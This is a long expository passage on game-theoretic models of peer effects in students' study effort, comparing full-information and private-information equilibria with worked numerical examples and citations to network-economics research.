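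The floor matters more when efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one person makes more effort, the others have less reason to. If Ben takes good notes, Ana can skip the lecture. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study games in which each player wants to do 1 − δS, where S is the sum of her neighbours' efforts, or nothing if that number is negative. Influence changes sign with every link, because if my neighbour does more, I do less, and my other neighbours then do more. An equilibrium always exists, since nobody does more than she would alone, but there may be several.

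Consider four players in a line. When δ is below about 0.618, there is one equilibrium, and all four players are active. When δ = 0.8, there are three equilibria. In one, everyone is active, with efforts of about 0.86 at the ends and 0.17 in the middle. In another, one end player exerts effort 1, her neighbour exerts none, and the remaining two exert about 0.56 each. The third is the mirror image of the second.

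Bramoullé and colleagues show that the network's lowest eigenvalue, which is negative, now plays the role of the highest. If δ times its absolute value is below 1, the equilibrium is unique. If the product is above 1, every stable equilibrium has at least one inactive player, so the equilibrium in which all four are active at δ = 0.8 is unstable. The lowest eigenvalue is large in absolute value when a network has two sides, with many links between them and few within each. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players with three links each. In one, all of each player's links go to the opposite side, and the equilibrium in which everyone does the same amount is stable only for δ below 1/3. In the other, some players who share a neighbour are also linked to each other, and the limit is 1/2. When their common neighbour changes her effort, two linked players share the adjustment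 instead of both reacting in full.

### A class of 25

In a class of 25 students with equal weights, each classmate has a weight of 1/24. Let β = 0.5 and raise one student's own incentive by an hour. Call her total response d and the response of each classmate c. Then

d = 1 + 0.5c and c = 0.5 × (d + 23c)/24.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 12.25c = 0.5, so c ≈ 0.041 and d ≈ 1.020. Each classmate studies about two and a half minutes more. The 24 classmates together add 0.98 hours and the student herself adds 1.02, so the class total rises by 2 hours. For a class of n students, c = β/[(1−β)(n−1+β)], which is roughly inversely proportional to class size.

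The total peer effect is thus as strong as in a pair of friends, where the same hour would also raise the total by 2 hours. But in a pair, the one friend accounts for 2/3 of an hour of that increase. Knowing a particular person's shock therefore matters a good deal in a pair and hardly at all in a class of 25.

### How could students get there?

Taken literally, the full-information game assumes that each student knows 24 other people's shocks, and probably nobody does. Its equilibrium may still describe the effort levels a group reaches if its members adjust to one another over time.

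Suppose the three students in the line start by studying as much as they would with no peers, and then each week choose their best response to the previous week's efforts.

| Week | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| 3 | 6.13 | 4.69 | 5.13 |
| Equilibrium | 6.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The largest distance from equilibrium halves each week, from 3 hours at the start to about ten seconds after ten weeks. Each week adds one more term of the infinite sum for M, so efforts in week k reflect only the incentives of people up to k links away. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) uses the same shrinking property to prove that a wider class of games with concave utilities has a unique equilibrium, and to bound the error that remains after each round.

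A student needs to know only her own incentive and her peers' recent average effort to take part in this process. She also doesn't need to move all the way to her best response each time. *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games with Time-Varying Connectivity and Population Fluctuation* (2023) considers players who take small steps in whichever direction currently improves their payoff. Their actions still converge to the Nash equilibrium, and no player has to observe the network.

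Players can learn to play an equilibrium with even less information. *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2018) considers players who see only their own payoffs and may not know that they are in a game. Each player tries a slightly higher or lower effort, then adjusts in the direction that raises their payoff, by an amount proportional to the gain or loss they saw. When higher effort by one player encourages higher effort by others, this process converges to a stable Nash equilibrium, except possibly in networks where the players form two sets with links only between the sets. The outcome depends on the learning rule, though. Bervoets and colleagues cite earlier work in which competing firms keep moving in one direction for as long as profits rise, and end up maximising their joint profit instead of reaching the Nash equilibrium.

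Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2018), in *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games*, ask what people can infer from their own payoffs if they know how those payoffs depend on their effort. In the line with complementarity, student 1 has a private return of 4, studies 6.5 hours and gets a utility of 21.125. She does not know how much her neighbour studies, but she can divide her utility by her effort, subtract her private return and add half her effort. The result, 3.25 − 4 + 3.25 = 2.5, is what her neighbour's effort adds to her return, so she can choose the right effort without knowing anybody's shock.

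A group is in a self-confirming equilibrium if everyone does what is best given her beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them, even if the beliefs are wrong. Battigalli and colleagues show that if everybody always finds some effort worthwhile, every self-confirming equilibrium of this game is a Nash equilibrium. But a person who does nothing gets a payoff of zero whatever her peers do, so she learns nothing about them. If she wrongly believes that their effort would make hers not worthwhile, she never finds out. In one of their examples, four players with positive influence on each other have a single Nash equilibrium and 16 self-confirming ones, one for every possible set of active players. Students who have some reason of their own to study, and who know that their peers' effort never discourages them, would not end up doing nothing because of such a belief.

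Mistaken beliefs are harder to correct under conformity, because a student's discomfort depends on how far she is from the norm, not on whether she is above or below it. Suppose she has a private return of 8 and φ = 0.5, and her only friend studies 6 hours whatever she does. Her best response is (8 + 0.5 × 6)/1.5, or about 7.3 hours. But if she believes that her friend studies 14 hours, she studies (8 + 0.5 × 14)/1.5 = 10 hours. She expects to be 4 hours away from her friend, and she is, so her utility matches her prediction and gives her no reason to revise her belief. The two motives produce the same Nash equilibrium, but it is harder to reach from payoffs alone under conformity. A student who sometimes sees her friend in the library would discover the mistake.

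Something similar happens when people benefit from the general level of activity as well as from their own peers, perhaps because a studious class is quieter. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, three players in a line wrongly believe that each is directly linked to both of the others. The players at the ends mistake part of the general benefit for a reward to their own effort, so they increase their effort. This raises the general benefit, which misleads them further. They end up with efforts of about 1.6, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 in the Nash equilibrium.

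This learning takes time, and the shocks must stay the same while it happens. If a student likes algebra, her friends have time to adjust to her effort, even if they never learn the reason for it, but a bad week is over before they can respond. If shocks are new every week, a student who watches her peers learns only how much they usually study. She then responds to their expected effort, as in the private-information game.

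## What is the equilibrium when each student has private information?

A student who does not know her classmates' shocks responds to the effort she expects from them:

y_i = m_i + e_i + β Σ_j a_ij E_i[y_j].

The effort a student should expect from her classmates depends on how they respond to their own shocks, which depends on what they expect from her. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, all these expectations must be consistent with one another for every shock that any student might have.

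### The Bayesian game

Blume and colleagues set up such a game for a school, with a common prior over public characteristics and private types. A student's private type is something only she knows, such as her ability or her family's attitude to education. They use the conformity utility, so the shock e_i is the private type divided by 1+φ. If the average private type varies with public characteristics, everybody can work out that average, so it belongs in m_i, and e_i is only what remains.

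Their Theorem 1 needs few assumptions. The taste for conformity and the weights can't be negative, each row of A sums to 1 (or to 0 for a student without peers), and private types have finite variance. The game then has exactly one Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which student i's effort is

y_i = Σ_j M_ij m_j + μ_i + e_i.

The sum Σ_j M_ij m_j is her response to public characteristics. It applies the full-information formula to the public parts alone, because everybody knows those and can work out their effects along every chain of influence. Suppose the school announces that student 2, in the middle of the line of three, has won a scholarship that raises her incentive by an hour. Efforts rise by 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3 of an hour, as in the full-information game, even though the students still can't see one another's shocks.

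Her own shock, e_i, raises her effort one for one, since she can act on it without knowing anything about anybody else.

The belief term, μ_i, covers what her own shock leads her to expect about the others' shocks, their beliefs about her shock, and so on. It can depend only on the public characteristics and e_i, because she knows nothing else. If private types are independent of characteristics, μ_i depends on e_i alone, and Blume and colleagues then include it in the regression's error term. They add that beliefs may need more careful treatment when students choose their own network, since characteristics and private types may then be correlated.

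The theorem also covers students who differ in their taste for conformity, and it holds under complementarity as long as φ is below 1.

### Best responses to rules

The proof is a contraction argument. It uses a step that starts with any list of rules, one for each student, and replaces every rule with the best response to the others. This step brings any two lists closer together, and an equilibrium is a list that the step leaves unchanged.

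Now suppose we have two lists. For each student, we compute the root-mean-square difference between the hours the two lists prescribe, over all the shocks she might have. We call the largest of these the distance between the lists, and suppose it is 4 hours. When we replace each list with the best responses to it, m_i and e_i cancel out of the difference between the new lists, leaving β times the difference that student i expects in her peers' average effort. Averaging over peers and taking an expectation can't raise the root-mean-square difference above 4 hours, so with β = 0.5 the new lists are at most 2 hours apart.

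There is only one equilibrium, because the step brings any two different lists of rules closer together but leaves every equilibrium unchanged. An equilibrium exists because, if we repeat the step from any starting list, each change is at most half as large as the one before, so the rules converge to an equilibrium. The students who adjusted to one another week by week approached their Nash equilibrium for the same reason, although the step there changed three numbers rather than three rules.

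### Independent shocks

The simplest case is the one in which shocks are independent across students, given the public characteristics. Student i's shock then tells her nothing about student j's, so she expects the same effort from student j as anybody who knows only the public characteristics. Write ŷ_j for that expected effort. Her best response is

y_i = m_i + e_i + β Σ_j a_ij ŷ_j.

We can find ŷ by taking the expectation of both sides, given the public characteristics. The shock averages zero, which leaves

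ŷ_i = m_i + β Σ_j a_ij ŷ_j.

These are the equations of the full-information game with m in place of m + e, so ŷ = Mm. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y_i − ŷ_i = e_i, and therefore

y = Mm + e.

The belief term has disappeared. Each student does what everyone expected of her, plus her own shock.

In the line of three students with β = 0.5, suppose the public parts are 4, 2 and 3 hours, so expected efforts are 6.5, 5 and 5.5 hours. Suppose also that student 2 has a shock of one hour and the others have none.

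| | No shocks | Only student 2 knows her shock | Everyone knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.17 |
| Student 2 | 5 | 6 | 6.33 |
| Student 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.17 |

The shock changes efforts by (0, 1, 0) when it is private and by (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) under full information. Student 2's own response is smaller in the private case because her neighbours do not raise their efforts, so she has no reason to raise hers further.

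If student 1 later found out that student 2 had studied 6 hours, she would wish she had studied 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 hours instead of 6.5. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each student chooses the best effort given what she knows, which is usually not the best effort given what the others actually do.

Theoretical work commonly assumes independence. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) does so for price-setting firms that each privately know their own demand or cost. The equilibrium of that game is unique and stable when the strength of influence is below 1/(n−1), the same limit Zenou gives for people who respond to the sum of n−1 friends' efforts.

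### When one's own shock is news about others

Classmates' shocks are often correlated. If a new teacher is good, everyone in the class finds the subject more interesting than usual, and a student who notices her own interest can guess that others share it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each other's only peers, with β = 0.5 and public parts of 5 hours each, so each expects the other to study 10 hours on average. Their shocks are jointly normal with equal variances and correlation ρ, so Ana's best estimate of Ben's shock is ρ times her own.

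Now suppose that Ben follows the rule 10 + s·e_B, where s is the slope of his effort in his own shock. Ana expects him to study 10 + sρ·e_A hours, and her best response is

5 + e_A + 0.5(10 + sρ·e_A) = 10 + (1 + 0.5sρ)e_A.

She therefore follows the same rule as Ben if s = 1 + 0.5ρs. For any β, the condition is s = 1 + βρs, so

s = 1/(1 − βρ).

With β = 0.5, the slope is 1 when the shocks are unrelated and 1.67 when ρ = 0.8. It reaches 2 when ρ = 1, since each student then knows the other's shock exactly and an extra hour for both has its full effect of 1/(1−β). If ρ = −0.8, perhaps because Ana and Ben compete for the one quiet desk in the house, a good week for Ana suggests a bad one for Ben, and the slope is only 0.71.

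To see where the 1.67 comes from, let Ana's shock be one hour.

- Her own shock adds 1 hour.
- She expects Ben's shock to be 0.8, and half of that adds 0.4.
- She expects Ben to estimate her shock at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and this adds 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16.
- The next link in the chain adds 0.064, and so on.

The third item is the least obvious because Ana knows that her own shock is 1. But Ben's effort depends on his estimate of it, so she has to use her estimate of his estimate.

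This result doesn't require a normal distribution. Suppose every week is either good (a shock of +1) or bad (−1), each equally likely, and Ana thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Ben's week is the same kind as hers. Her estimate of his shock is again 0.8 times her own, so the slope is again 1.67. They each study 11.67 hours in a good week and 8.33 in a bad one.

Uniqueness, however, requires finite variance. Suppose efforts are complements with β = ρ = 0.5, shocks are normal with variance 1, and Ben adds exp(e_B²/2) hours to his rule. Given her own shock, Ana expects him to add 2·exp(e_A²/2) hours. She responds by adding half of that, exp(e_A²/2), to her own rule. The new rules are best responses to each other and would form a second equilibrium, but the theorem excludes them because the average addition is infinite. This exclusion is reasonable, since nobody studies for an infinite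 number of hours on average.

### Beliefs about beliefs in a network

With more than two students, Ana's estimate of Ben's estimate becomes a chain that runs through the network. Blume and colleagues substitute the best response into itself again and again, which in the present notation gives

y_i = Σ_j M_ij m_j + e_i + β Σ_j a_ij E_i[e_j] + β² Σ_j Σ_k a_ij a_jk E_i[E_j[e_k]] + …

The terms after e_i make up μ_i. The chains of links and their weights are the same as in the spillover matrix, but each shock now enters through the nested expectations of the students along the chain. If everyone knows all the shocks, the expectations drop out and the terms in e add up to Me. If the shocks are independent, every term after e_i is zero. This includes the terms for chains that lead back to student i, because her neighbours expect her shock to be zero.

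If the shocks of every pair of students have the same correlation ρ, and each student estimates another's shock as ρ times her own, then the slope of each student's effort on her own shock is 1/(1 − βρ). The slope is the same in any network because the weights on each student's peers sum to 1 and each step through the network multiplies the effect by βρ. In a class of 25 with β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, each student studies 1.11 hours more for every extra hour of her own incentive.

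Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, track such chains with a random walk when the set of possible signals is finite. In the random walk for M, a token passes from student to student. In their version, each position is a person together with what that person has seen, such as "Ana, in a good week". The probability of moving from there to "Ben, in a bad week" is the weight Ana gives Ben, multiplied by the probability that Ana, in a good week, assigns to Ben having a bad one. A table of these probabilities combines the network and the beliefs, and applying it repeatedly gives expectations of expectations to any depth.

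Golub and Morris mainly study what happens as people come to care almost exclusively about matching one another. If they share a common prior, everyone's action approaches the prior expectation, regardless of the network or the quality of anyone's signals. Ana and Ben behave similarly if we scale their incentives by 1−β, so that a larger β makes them care more about matching each other's effort without making them study more on average. The slope then becomes (1−β)/(1−βρ). With ρ = 0.8, it is 0.83 when β = 0.5, 0.36 when β = 0.9 and 0.05 when β = 0.99. When β = 0.99, Ana almost ignores her own shock because Ben can't see it and she mainly wants to match his effort.

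This result depends heavily on the common prior. Golub and Morris also consider people who agree on how to interpret signals but start from different priors. Their common action can then approach the prior expectation of whoever has the least precise signals, even when everybody's signals are very precise. Golub and Morris call this the tyranny of the least-informed. If people tend to think that those they want to match are slightly more optimistic than themselves, the common action can end up close to the most optimistic expectation anyone might hold. I doubt that β is anywhere near 1 in a classroom, but the examples show how much a prediction can depend on assuming a common prior.

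### A return that nobody knows

So far each student has known her own incentive. But students may be unsure what studying is worth, for instance because an exam is new. The return is then the same for everyone, and each student has only some evidence of what it is. *Network games with incomplete information* (de Martí Beltran and Zenou, 2015) analyses this problem for people who respond to the sum of their neighbours' efforts.

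Suppose the return is either 6 or 4, with equal probability. Each student receives a private signal, good or bad, which is right with probability 3/4, and the signals are independent conditional on the return. After a good signal, a student expects the return to be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5, and after a bad one she expects 4.5. She can also use her signal to predict her neighbours' signals. If hers is good, each neighbour's is good with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and bad with probability 0.375.

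Suppose three such students are connected in a line, and each responds to the sum of her neighbours' efforts with a strength of 0.5. Each student's effort is her average effort plus a response to the signal. Her average effort is the expected return of 5 multiplied by her Katz-Bonacich centrality, which we found earlier to be 3 for the end students and 4 for the middle one. The average efforts are therefore 15, 20 and 15 hours.

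For the response, let student i study t_i hours more than her average after a good signal and t_i hours less after a bad one. A student with a good signal expects neighbour j to depart from the average by 0.625t_j − 0.375t_j = 0.25t_j. Adding over her neighbours,

t_i = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 × Σ_j t_j.

This is again a centrality equation, but each link now carries a factor of 0.125 instead of 0.5. The solution is about 0.58 hours for the end students and 0.65 for the middle one. The middle student studies a third more than the others on average, but responds to her signal only about a ninth more strongly. Long chains contribute little to the response because a student's signal predicts her neighbour's signal poorly, and predicts what her neighbour expects of others even more poorly.

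De Martí Beltran and Zenou prove that effort in general, as in the example, is a weighted combination of Katz-Bonacich centralities that differ in how fast they discount long chains. The numbers 1 and 0.25 in the example are the eigenvalues of the information matrix, the table of probabilities that a neighbour has each signal given one's own. The working paper, *Network Games with Incomplete Information* (Zenou and De Martí, 2014), states that in general the eigenvalues of this matrix determine the discounts and its eigenvectors determine the weights. If the signals in the example were always right, the 0.25 would become 1, which is the full-information case. If they were uninformative, it would be 0, and students would not respond to them.

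### Public signals and central people

Some evidence about the return, such as a headmaster's speech about the new exam, reaches everybody at once. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, studies people who each see one private and one public signal of an unknown number, both with normally distributed errors. Each person wants their action to be close to the unknown number and to the actions of particular other people. Person i puts weight g_ij on matching person j. Each person's weights sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the weight on matching the unknown number.

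Let w be the private signal's share of the total precision, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. A person who wanted only to be right would give the public signal a weight of 1−w. The equilibrium weight, b_i, is

b_i = (1−w) + w Σ_j g_ij b_j.

The extra term appears because a public signal is a better guide to other people's actions than a private one. The more person i's neighbours rely on the public signal, the more person i should too. Solving these equations shows that b_i equals (1−w) times person i's Katz-Bonacich centrality, with each link discounted by w.

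Suppose the two signals are equally precise, so w = 0.5. Ben and Cara each put weight 0.8 on matching the other, and Ana puts weight 0.4 on matching Ben. A student who didn't try to match anyone would weight the two signals equally. Ana gives the public signal a weight of 0.67, and Ben and Cara give it 0.83. Ana's weight on the public signal is above one half partly because she tries to match Ben, and partly because Ben tries to match Cara.

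The differences between people come from how much each cares about matching others. If everyone put the same total weight on matching others, as when all students have the same β and respond to averages, everyone's centrality would be 1/(1 − βw) and position in the network would not affect how people use public signals.

Murayama also finds that a public signal can make someone in Ana's position worse off. Ben and Cara may follow the signal so closely, to stay near each other, that Ben moves away from the truth, and Ana then can't be close to both him and the truth. In Murayama's version of the three-person example, this can happen only if the private signal provides more than about 81 percent of the total precision.

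### How general are these results?

The examples above use particular distributions. Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018), in *Quadratic Games*, ask how far such results extend, and prove two theorems.

Their theorem for finite signals puts no restriction at all on who knows what. Signals may overlap, and one player's signal may reveal another's. The method is to treat each student with each possible signal as a separate unknown. For Ana and Ben with their good and bad weeks, there are four unknown efforts and four linear equations. The equation for Ana in a good week is

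y_A(good) = 6 + 0.5[0.9 y_B(good) + 0.1 y_B(bad)].

These linear equations have exactly one solution unless the matrix of coefficients has no inverse, in which case they have none or infinitely many. Lambert and colleagues show that if we multiply all the influences between players by a common factor, there is exactly one equilibrium for all but finitely many values of the factor. In the example, the exceptions are β = 1, −1, 1.25 and −1.25.

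An equilibrium that is unique in this sense may not be sensible. For example, with β = 1.5, in a good week Ana and Ben would each study 5 hours less than their average. Blume and colleagues' contraction argument applies to fewer games, but it also shows that repeated best responses lead to the equilibrium.

If there are infinitely many possible signals, as with a normal distribution, Lambert and colleagues also need to assume that a player's estimate of anyone else's signal is a linear function of her own. The conclusion is weaker too, because the theorem shows that there is exactly one equilibrium in linear rules, with the same rare exceptions, but does not exclude others with curved rules. Normal signals satisfy the assumption, as do some others, such as independent signals of which each player sees a subset. It fails if, for example, an unusually good week and an unusually bad week for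 Ana both suggest a good week for Ben. Ana's best response is then curved even if Ben's rule is linear.

Ui (2015), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, closes this gap for many games. Let v_i be the difference between student i's efforts in two supposed equilibria. Subtracting one best response from the other gives v_i = β Σ_j a_ij E_i[v_j]. If we multiply this by v_i, take expectations and add up over students, we find that the expected value of

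Σ_i v_i (v_i − β Σ_j a_ij v_j)

is zero. Ui's condition is that the matrix I − βA is positive definite, which means that this sum is positive for every list of numbers v that are not all zero. The two equilibria must then be the same. The argument needs finite variance but no particular distribution of signals, and it works for negative influences as well as positive ones.

In the line of three students who respond to averages, the condition fails when β is above about 0.94, although we know from the contraction argument that the equilibrium is still unique. Ui points out that multiplying a player's utility by a positive number doesn't change her behaviour, so the condition only needs to hold after some such rescaling. If we double student 2's utility, the condition holds for every β below 1.

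The framework of Lambert and colleagues also allows the strength of influence to be uncertain. They prove that there is always exactly one linear equilibrium when each player wants to be close to her own target and to other players, as in the conformity game, and the targets and signals are normal. In one example, all players have the same unknown target and receive noisy signals of it, with noise making up half of each signal's variance. Two equally common types of player put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on matching the others. If a player's type reveals nothing about the others' types, actions change on average by 0.33 for each unit of a player's signal. If everyone is always of the same type and knows it, they change on average by 0.31. The average weight on matching is the same in both cases, so replacing an uncertain influence with its average is not enough. *Network Beliefs and Behavior with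 Peer Effects* (2023) studies uncertainty about who is linked to whom, which also leads to chains of beliefs about beliefs.

These results also cover classrooms where students know some, but not all, of each other's shocks. Suppose the three students in the line have independent shocks, and neighbours tell each other theirs. All three then know student 2's shock, and a one-hour increase in it changes efforts by (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), as under full information. Only students 1 and 2 know student 1's shock. Student 3 does not react to it, so a one-hour increase changes the efforts of students 1 and 2 by z₁ = 1 + 0.5z₂ and z₂ = 0.25z₁, and the three efforts change by (8/7, 2/7, 0). Under full information they would change by (7/6, 1/3, 1/6). Sharing shocks with neighbours therefore moves students 1 and 2 most of the way from their private-information responses to their full-information ones.

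*Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (2026) finds a unique equilibrium of the same linear form when people truthfully share normally distributed signals with their neighbours. It also shows that if people can choose what to report, there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. If Ana ignores what Ben tells her about his week, Ben has no reason to tell her the truth.

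## When can an analyst not tell the two games apart?

Equilibrium effort is y = M(m + e) under full information, and y = Mm + e when shocks are private and independent. The formulas differ only in whether M multiplies the shocks. The analyst never sees the shocks, so whether she can tell the games apart depends on which features of the data she examines and what she assumes about the shocks.

### Both games have the same averages

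If the characteristics and the network are fixed, so are m and M. Effort is M(m + e) in the full-information game and Mm + e in the private-information game. The shocks average zero, so average effort is Mm in both, and the games are equivalent in means. In the line of three students with β = 0.5 and public parts of 4, 2 and 3 hours, average efforts are 6.5, 5 and 5.5 hours in both games.

The result also holds when private shocks are correlated, although the private-information equilibrium then contains a belief term. To prove it, start from the best response

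y_i = m_i + e_i + β Σ_j a_ij E_i[y_j]

and average both sides over all the shocks that could occur, given the public information. The shock e_i drops out. Student i's forecast of student j's effort is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but if the students share a common prior, it is right on average. So E_i[y_j] averages ŷ_j, the average effort of student j, which leaves

ŷ_i = m_i + β Σ_j a_ij ŷ_j, and so ŷ = Mm.

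This argument doesn't depend on what each student knows beyond the public information. When Ana's and Ben's shocks had a correlation of 0.8, each reacted to a private shock with a slope of 1.67 instead of 1, but they still studied 10 hours on average. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris make the same point about network games with normally distributed shocks in their 2018 conference slides, *Information and Interaction*. The network and the average incentives determine average actions, and information affects only how actions vary around those averages.

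Lewbel and colleagues note the equivalence in a remark on their model of test scores. In their main model, a student's score depends on her friends' actual scores, as under full information. They then write down an alternative in which it depends on the scores she expects, given the network and everyone's characteristics, and in which each student has a private shock independent of her classmates'. In the notation used here, both models imply

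E[y | A, x] = (I − βA)⁻¹m.

Project STAR did not record friendships, so Lewbel and colleagues do not observe A and instead average this expression over the networks a class might have. The expression is the same in both games, so its average is too, and the games remain equivalent. The researchers estimate a peer effect of 0.85 in small classes and 0.92 in large ones from how average scores vary with classmates' characteristics, and these estimates fit either game.

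The averages would be the same whether the students were responding to their peers' actual effort or to the effort they expected from them. Researchers often associate regressions on peers' actual effort with full information, which is the natural reading of the equation. Miyashita (2024), in *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, describes the standard network regressions as Nash equilibria of games with complete information, following Bergemann and Morris in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*.

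The equivalence also explains the puzzle about the Dartmouth roommates. A regression on predicted grades uses only averages, in which roommates' unexpectedly good and bad terms cancel out.

### What the result needs

The proof uses linearity, because averaging a linear function of the shocks gives the same result as applying the function to their average. It also uses β < 1, which ensures that M exists and that the equilibrium is unique. Lewbel and colleagues assume that the rows of the weights matrix sum to 1, but the equivalence holds without this assumption as long as M exists and the private-information game has a single equilibrium.

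For the two games to look the same, everybody must know the network. If students see only their own links, they have to guess how their friends' friends will affect their friends. *Seeing the forest for the trees?* (2018), a study of how much people know about their networks, finds that average effort then depends on the inverse of I − βE[A], where E[A] is the average network. Under full information, it depends on the average of the inverses, which is generally different.

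Students must also know the characteristics that the analyst uses. Suppose the analyst has last year's test scores from the school's records, but the students have never seen one another's scores. If a high score raises student 2's incentive by an hour, average efforts in the line change by (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) under full information, but by (0, 1, 0) if student 2's neighbours don't know the score. The analyst could then tell the games apart from average efforts alone. In *Identification of Social Interactions*, Blume, Brock and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people know the average characteristics of their group. They consider it possible in some settings, though, since residents may know their neighbourhood's average income without knowing how hard its children work at school.

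Average effort is the same in both games even if shocks do not average zero given the network and characteristics. Suppose motivated students make friends with each other. Friendships are then related to motivation, so the average shock given the network and characteristics is a list of numbers b rather than zero. The students also see the network, so they take b into account, and average effort is M(m + b) in both games. The analyst may mistake the students' similar motivation for a peer effect, but she will make the same mistake whichever game they played.

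Lastly, the proof requires the common prior. Suppose Ana and Ben, each with a public part of 5 hours and β = 0.5, both believe that the other's shock averages one hour, when it actually averages zero. Each also knows that the other believes this. Each then expects the other to study z = 5 + 1 + 0.5z hours, so z = 12. They actually study 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 hours on average, compared with 10 under full information. Mistaken beliefs cancel out in the averages only if some are too high and others too low.

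### Independent shocks

The analyst also sees how efforts vary around their averages. Student i's residual, r_i, is her effort minus its average given the characteristics and the network. If shocks are independent, the residuals are r = e in the private-information game and r = Me in the full-information game.

In the line of three, let every shock have a variance of 1. Under full information, the covariance of two students' residuals is the sum of M_ik M_jk over all students k whose shocks affect them. For students 1 and 2 this is

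(7/6)(1/3) + (2/3)(4/3) + (1/6)(1/3) = 4/3.

The same calculation gives the other entries.

| | Private information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, student 1 or 3 | 1 | 11/6 |
| Variance, student 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Covariance of neighbours | 0 | 4/3 |
| Covariance of students 1 and 3 | 0 | 5/6 |

Under full information, the residuals of neighbours have a correlation of about 0.70, and those of the end students 0.45, even though the end students pay no attention to each other. An analyst would not need much data to notice these correlations, because with 100 such groups, truly uncorrelated residuals would usually show a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2.

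The shocks don't need to have equal variances. Under full information, every term in the covariance between two students' residuals is positive or zero, and at least one is positive if both students react to some shock. Two students connected by a chain of influence therefore always have positively correlated residuals. In the private-information game, independent shocks leave residuals uncorrelated. So an analyst who is sure that the shocks are independent and has measured the averages correctly can tell the two games apart by checking whether friends' residuals are correlated.

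### From private information to full information

Few analysts can be sure that shocks are uncorrelated across people, because friends tend to be alike and catch the same colds. If the analyst allows any pattern of correlation between shocks, either game can produce the same data as the other.

Start with a private-information game whose equilibrium efforts are Mm + r. If the shocks are independent, r is simply e, and otherwise it also contains the belief term. Now imagine another class with the same characteristics, network and β, in which everyone knows everything and the shocks are

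u = (I − βA)r.

These shocks average zero, because r does. The full-information efforts are

M(m + u) = Mm + M(I − βA)r = Mm + r,

since M is the inverse of I − βA. The efforts of the two classes are therefore identical for every value of r, so their distributions are identical too. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

In the line of three with independent private shocks, the imitation requires

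u₁ = e₁ − ½e₂, u₂ = e₂ − ¼(e₁ + e₃), u₃ = e₃ − ½e₂.

When e₂ is one hour, the incentives of student 2's neighbours fall by half an hour each, which cancels the half hour that her extra effort would otherwise have added to theirs. If the original shocks have a variance of 1, the new shocks of neighbours have a correlation of −0.63.

It is hard to see why friends' incentives would offset each other so precisely. So if the averages suggest a strong peer effect but friends' residuals are unrelated, private information seems the better explanation. But this judgement depends on what we know about friends, because the data fit both explanations equally well.

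### From full information to private information

For the opposite direction, suppose the students played the full-information game and their residuals are jointly normal with covariance matrix V. We want a private-information game that produces the same data. Give each student the private shock

t_i = κ_i r_i, where κ_i = 1 − β Σ_j a_ij V_ij/V_ii,

and let her know only this shock and the public information. As long as κ_i is not zero, knowing t_i amounts to knowing r_i.

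We need to show that it is an equilibrium for every student to choose ŷ_i + r_i, with ŷ = Mm as before. Suppose the others do so. With normal residuals, student i's best estimate of r_j is (V_ij/V_ii)r_i, so her best response is

m_i + κ_i r_i + β Σ_j a_ij [ŷ_j + (V_ij/V_ii)r_i].

The terms without r_i add up to m_i + β Σ_j a_ij ŷ_j, which is ŷ_i. The coefficient on r_i is κ_i + β Σ_j a_ij V_ij/V_ii, which is 1 by the definition of κ_i. Her best response is therefore ŷ_i + r_i, as required. Since the shocks have finite variance, the uniqueness theorem of Blume and colleagues rules out any other equilibrium. Efforts in this private-information game are normal with mean Mm and covariance V, as in the full-information game.

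For the full-information data in the table,

κ₁ = 1 − 0.5 × (4/3)/(11/6) = 7/11 and κ₂ = 1 − 0.5 × (4/3)/2 = 2/3,

and κ₃ is 7/11 as well. Suppose student 1 studies 1.1 hours more than her average. In the full-information account, this is the combined effect of everyone's shocks. In the private-information account, her own shock is 0.7 hours. It leads her to expect student 2 to be 0.8 hours above average, and half of that adds the remaining 0.4.

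In the private-information game, each student's effort depends only on her own shock, so the shocks must have the same correlations as the efforts, 0.70 for neighbours and 0.45 for the end students. Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern whenever each person receives a single normally distributed signal: the interaction affects how much people's actions vary, but the correlations come entirely from the signals. Positive correlation between friends' shocks is plausible, so a private-information game can produce the same data as a full-information game under ordinary assumptions about friendship. For a full-information game to reproduce private-information data, the shocks must offset each other.

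The numbers κ_i have a simple meaning. Multiply the best response by student i's own residual and take averages. Whether she responds to actual or expected effort, the result is

Cov(shock_i, effort_i) = V_ii − β Σ_j a_ij V_ij.

Bergemann and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for every information structure with normal signals. For student 1, both sides of the condition equal 7/6 in either account. The data and β therefore determine how a student's shock varies with her own effort, and κ_i r_i is the best estimate of her full-information shock given only that effort. But the data and β don't determine the shock's total variance, which for student 1 is 1 in the full-information account and only 0.74 in the private-information account.

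### Limits of the imitation

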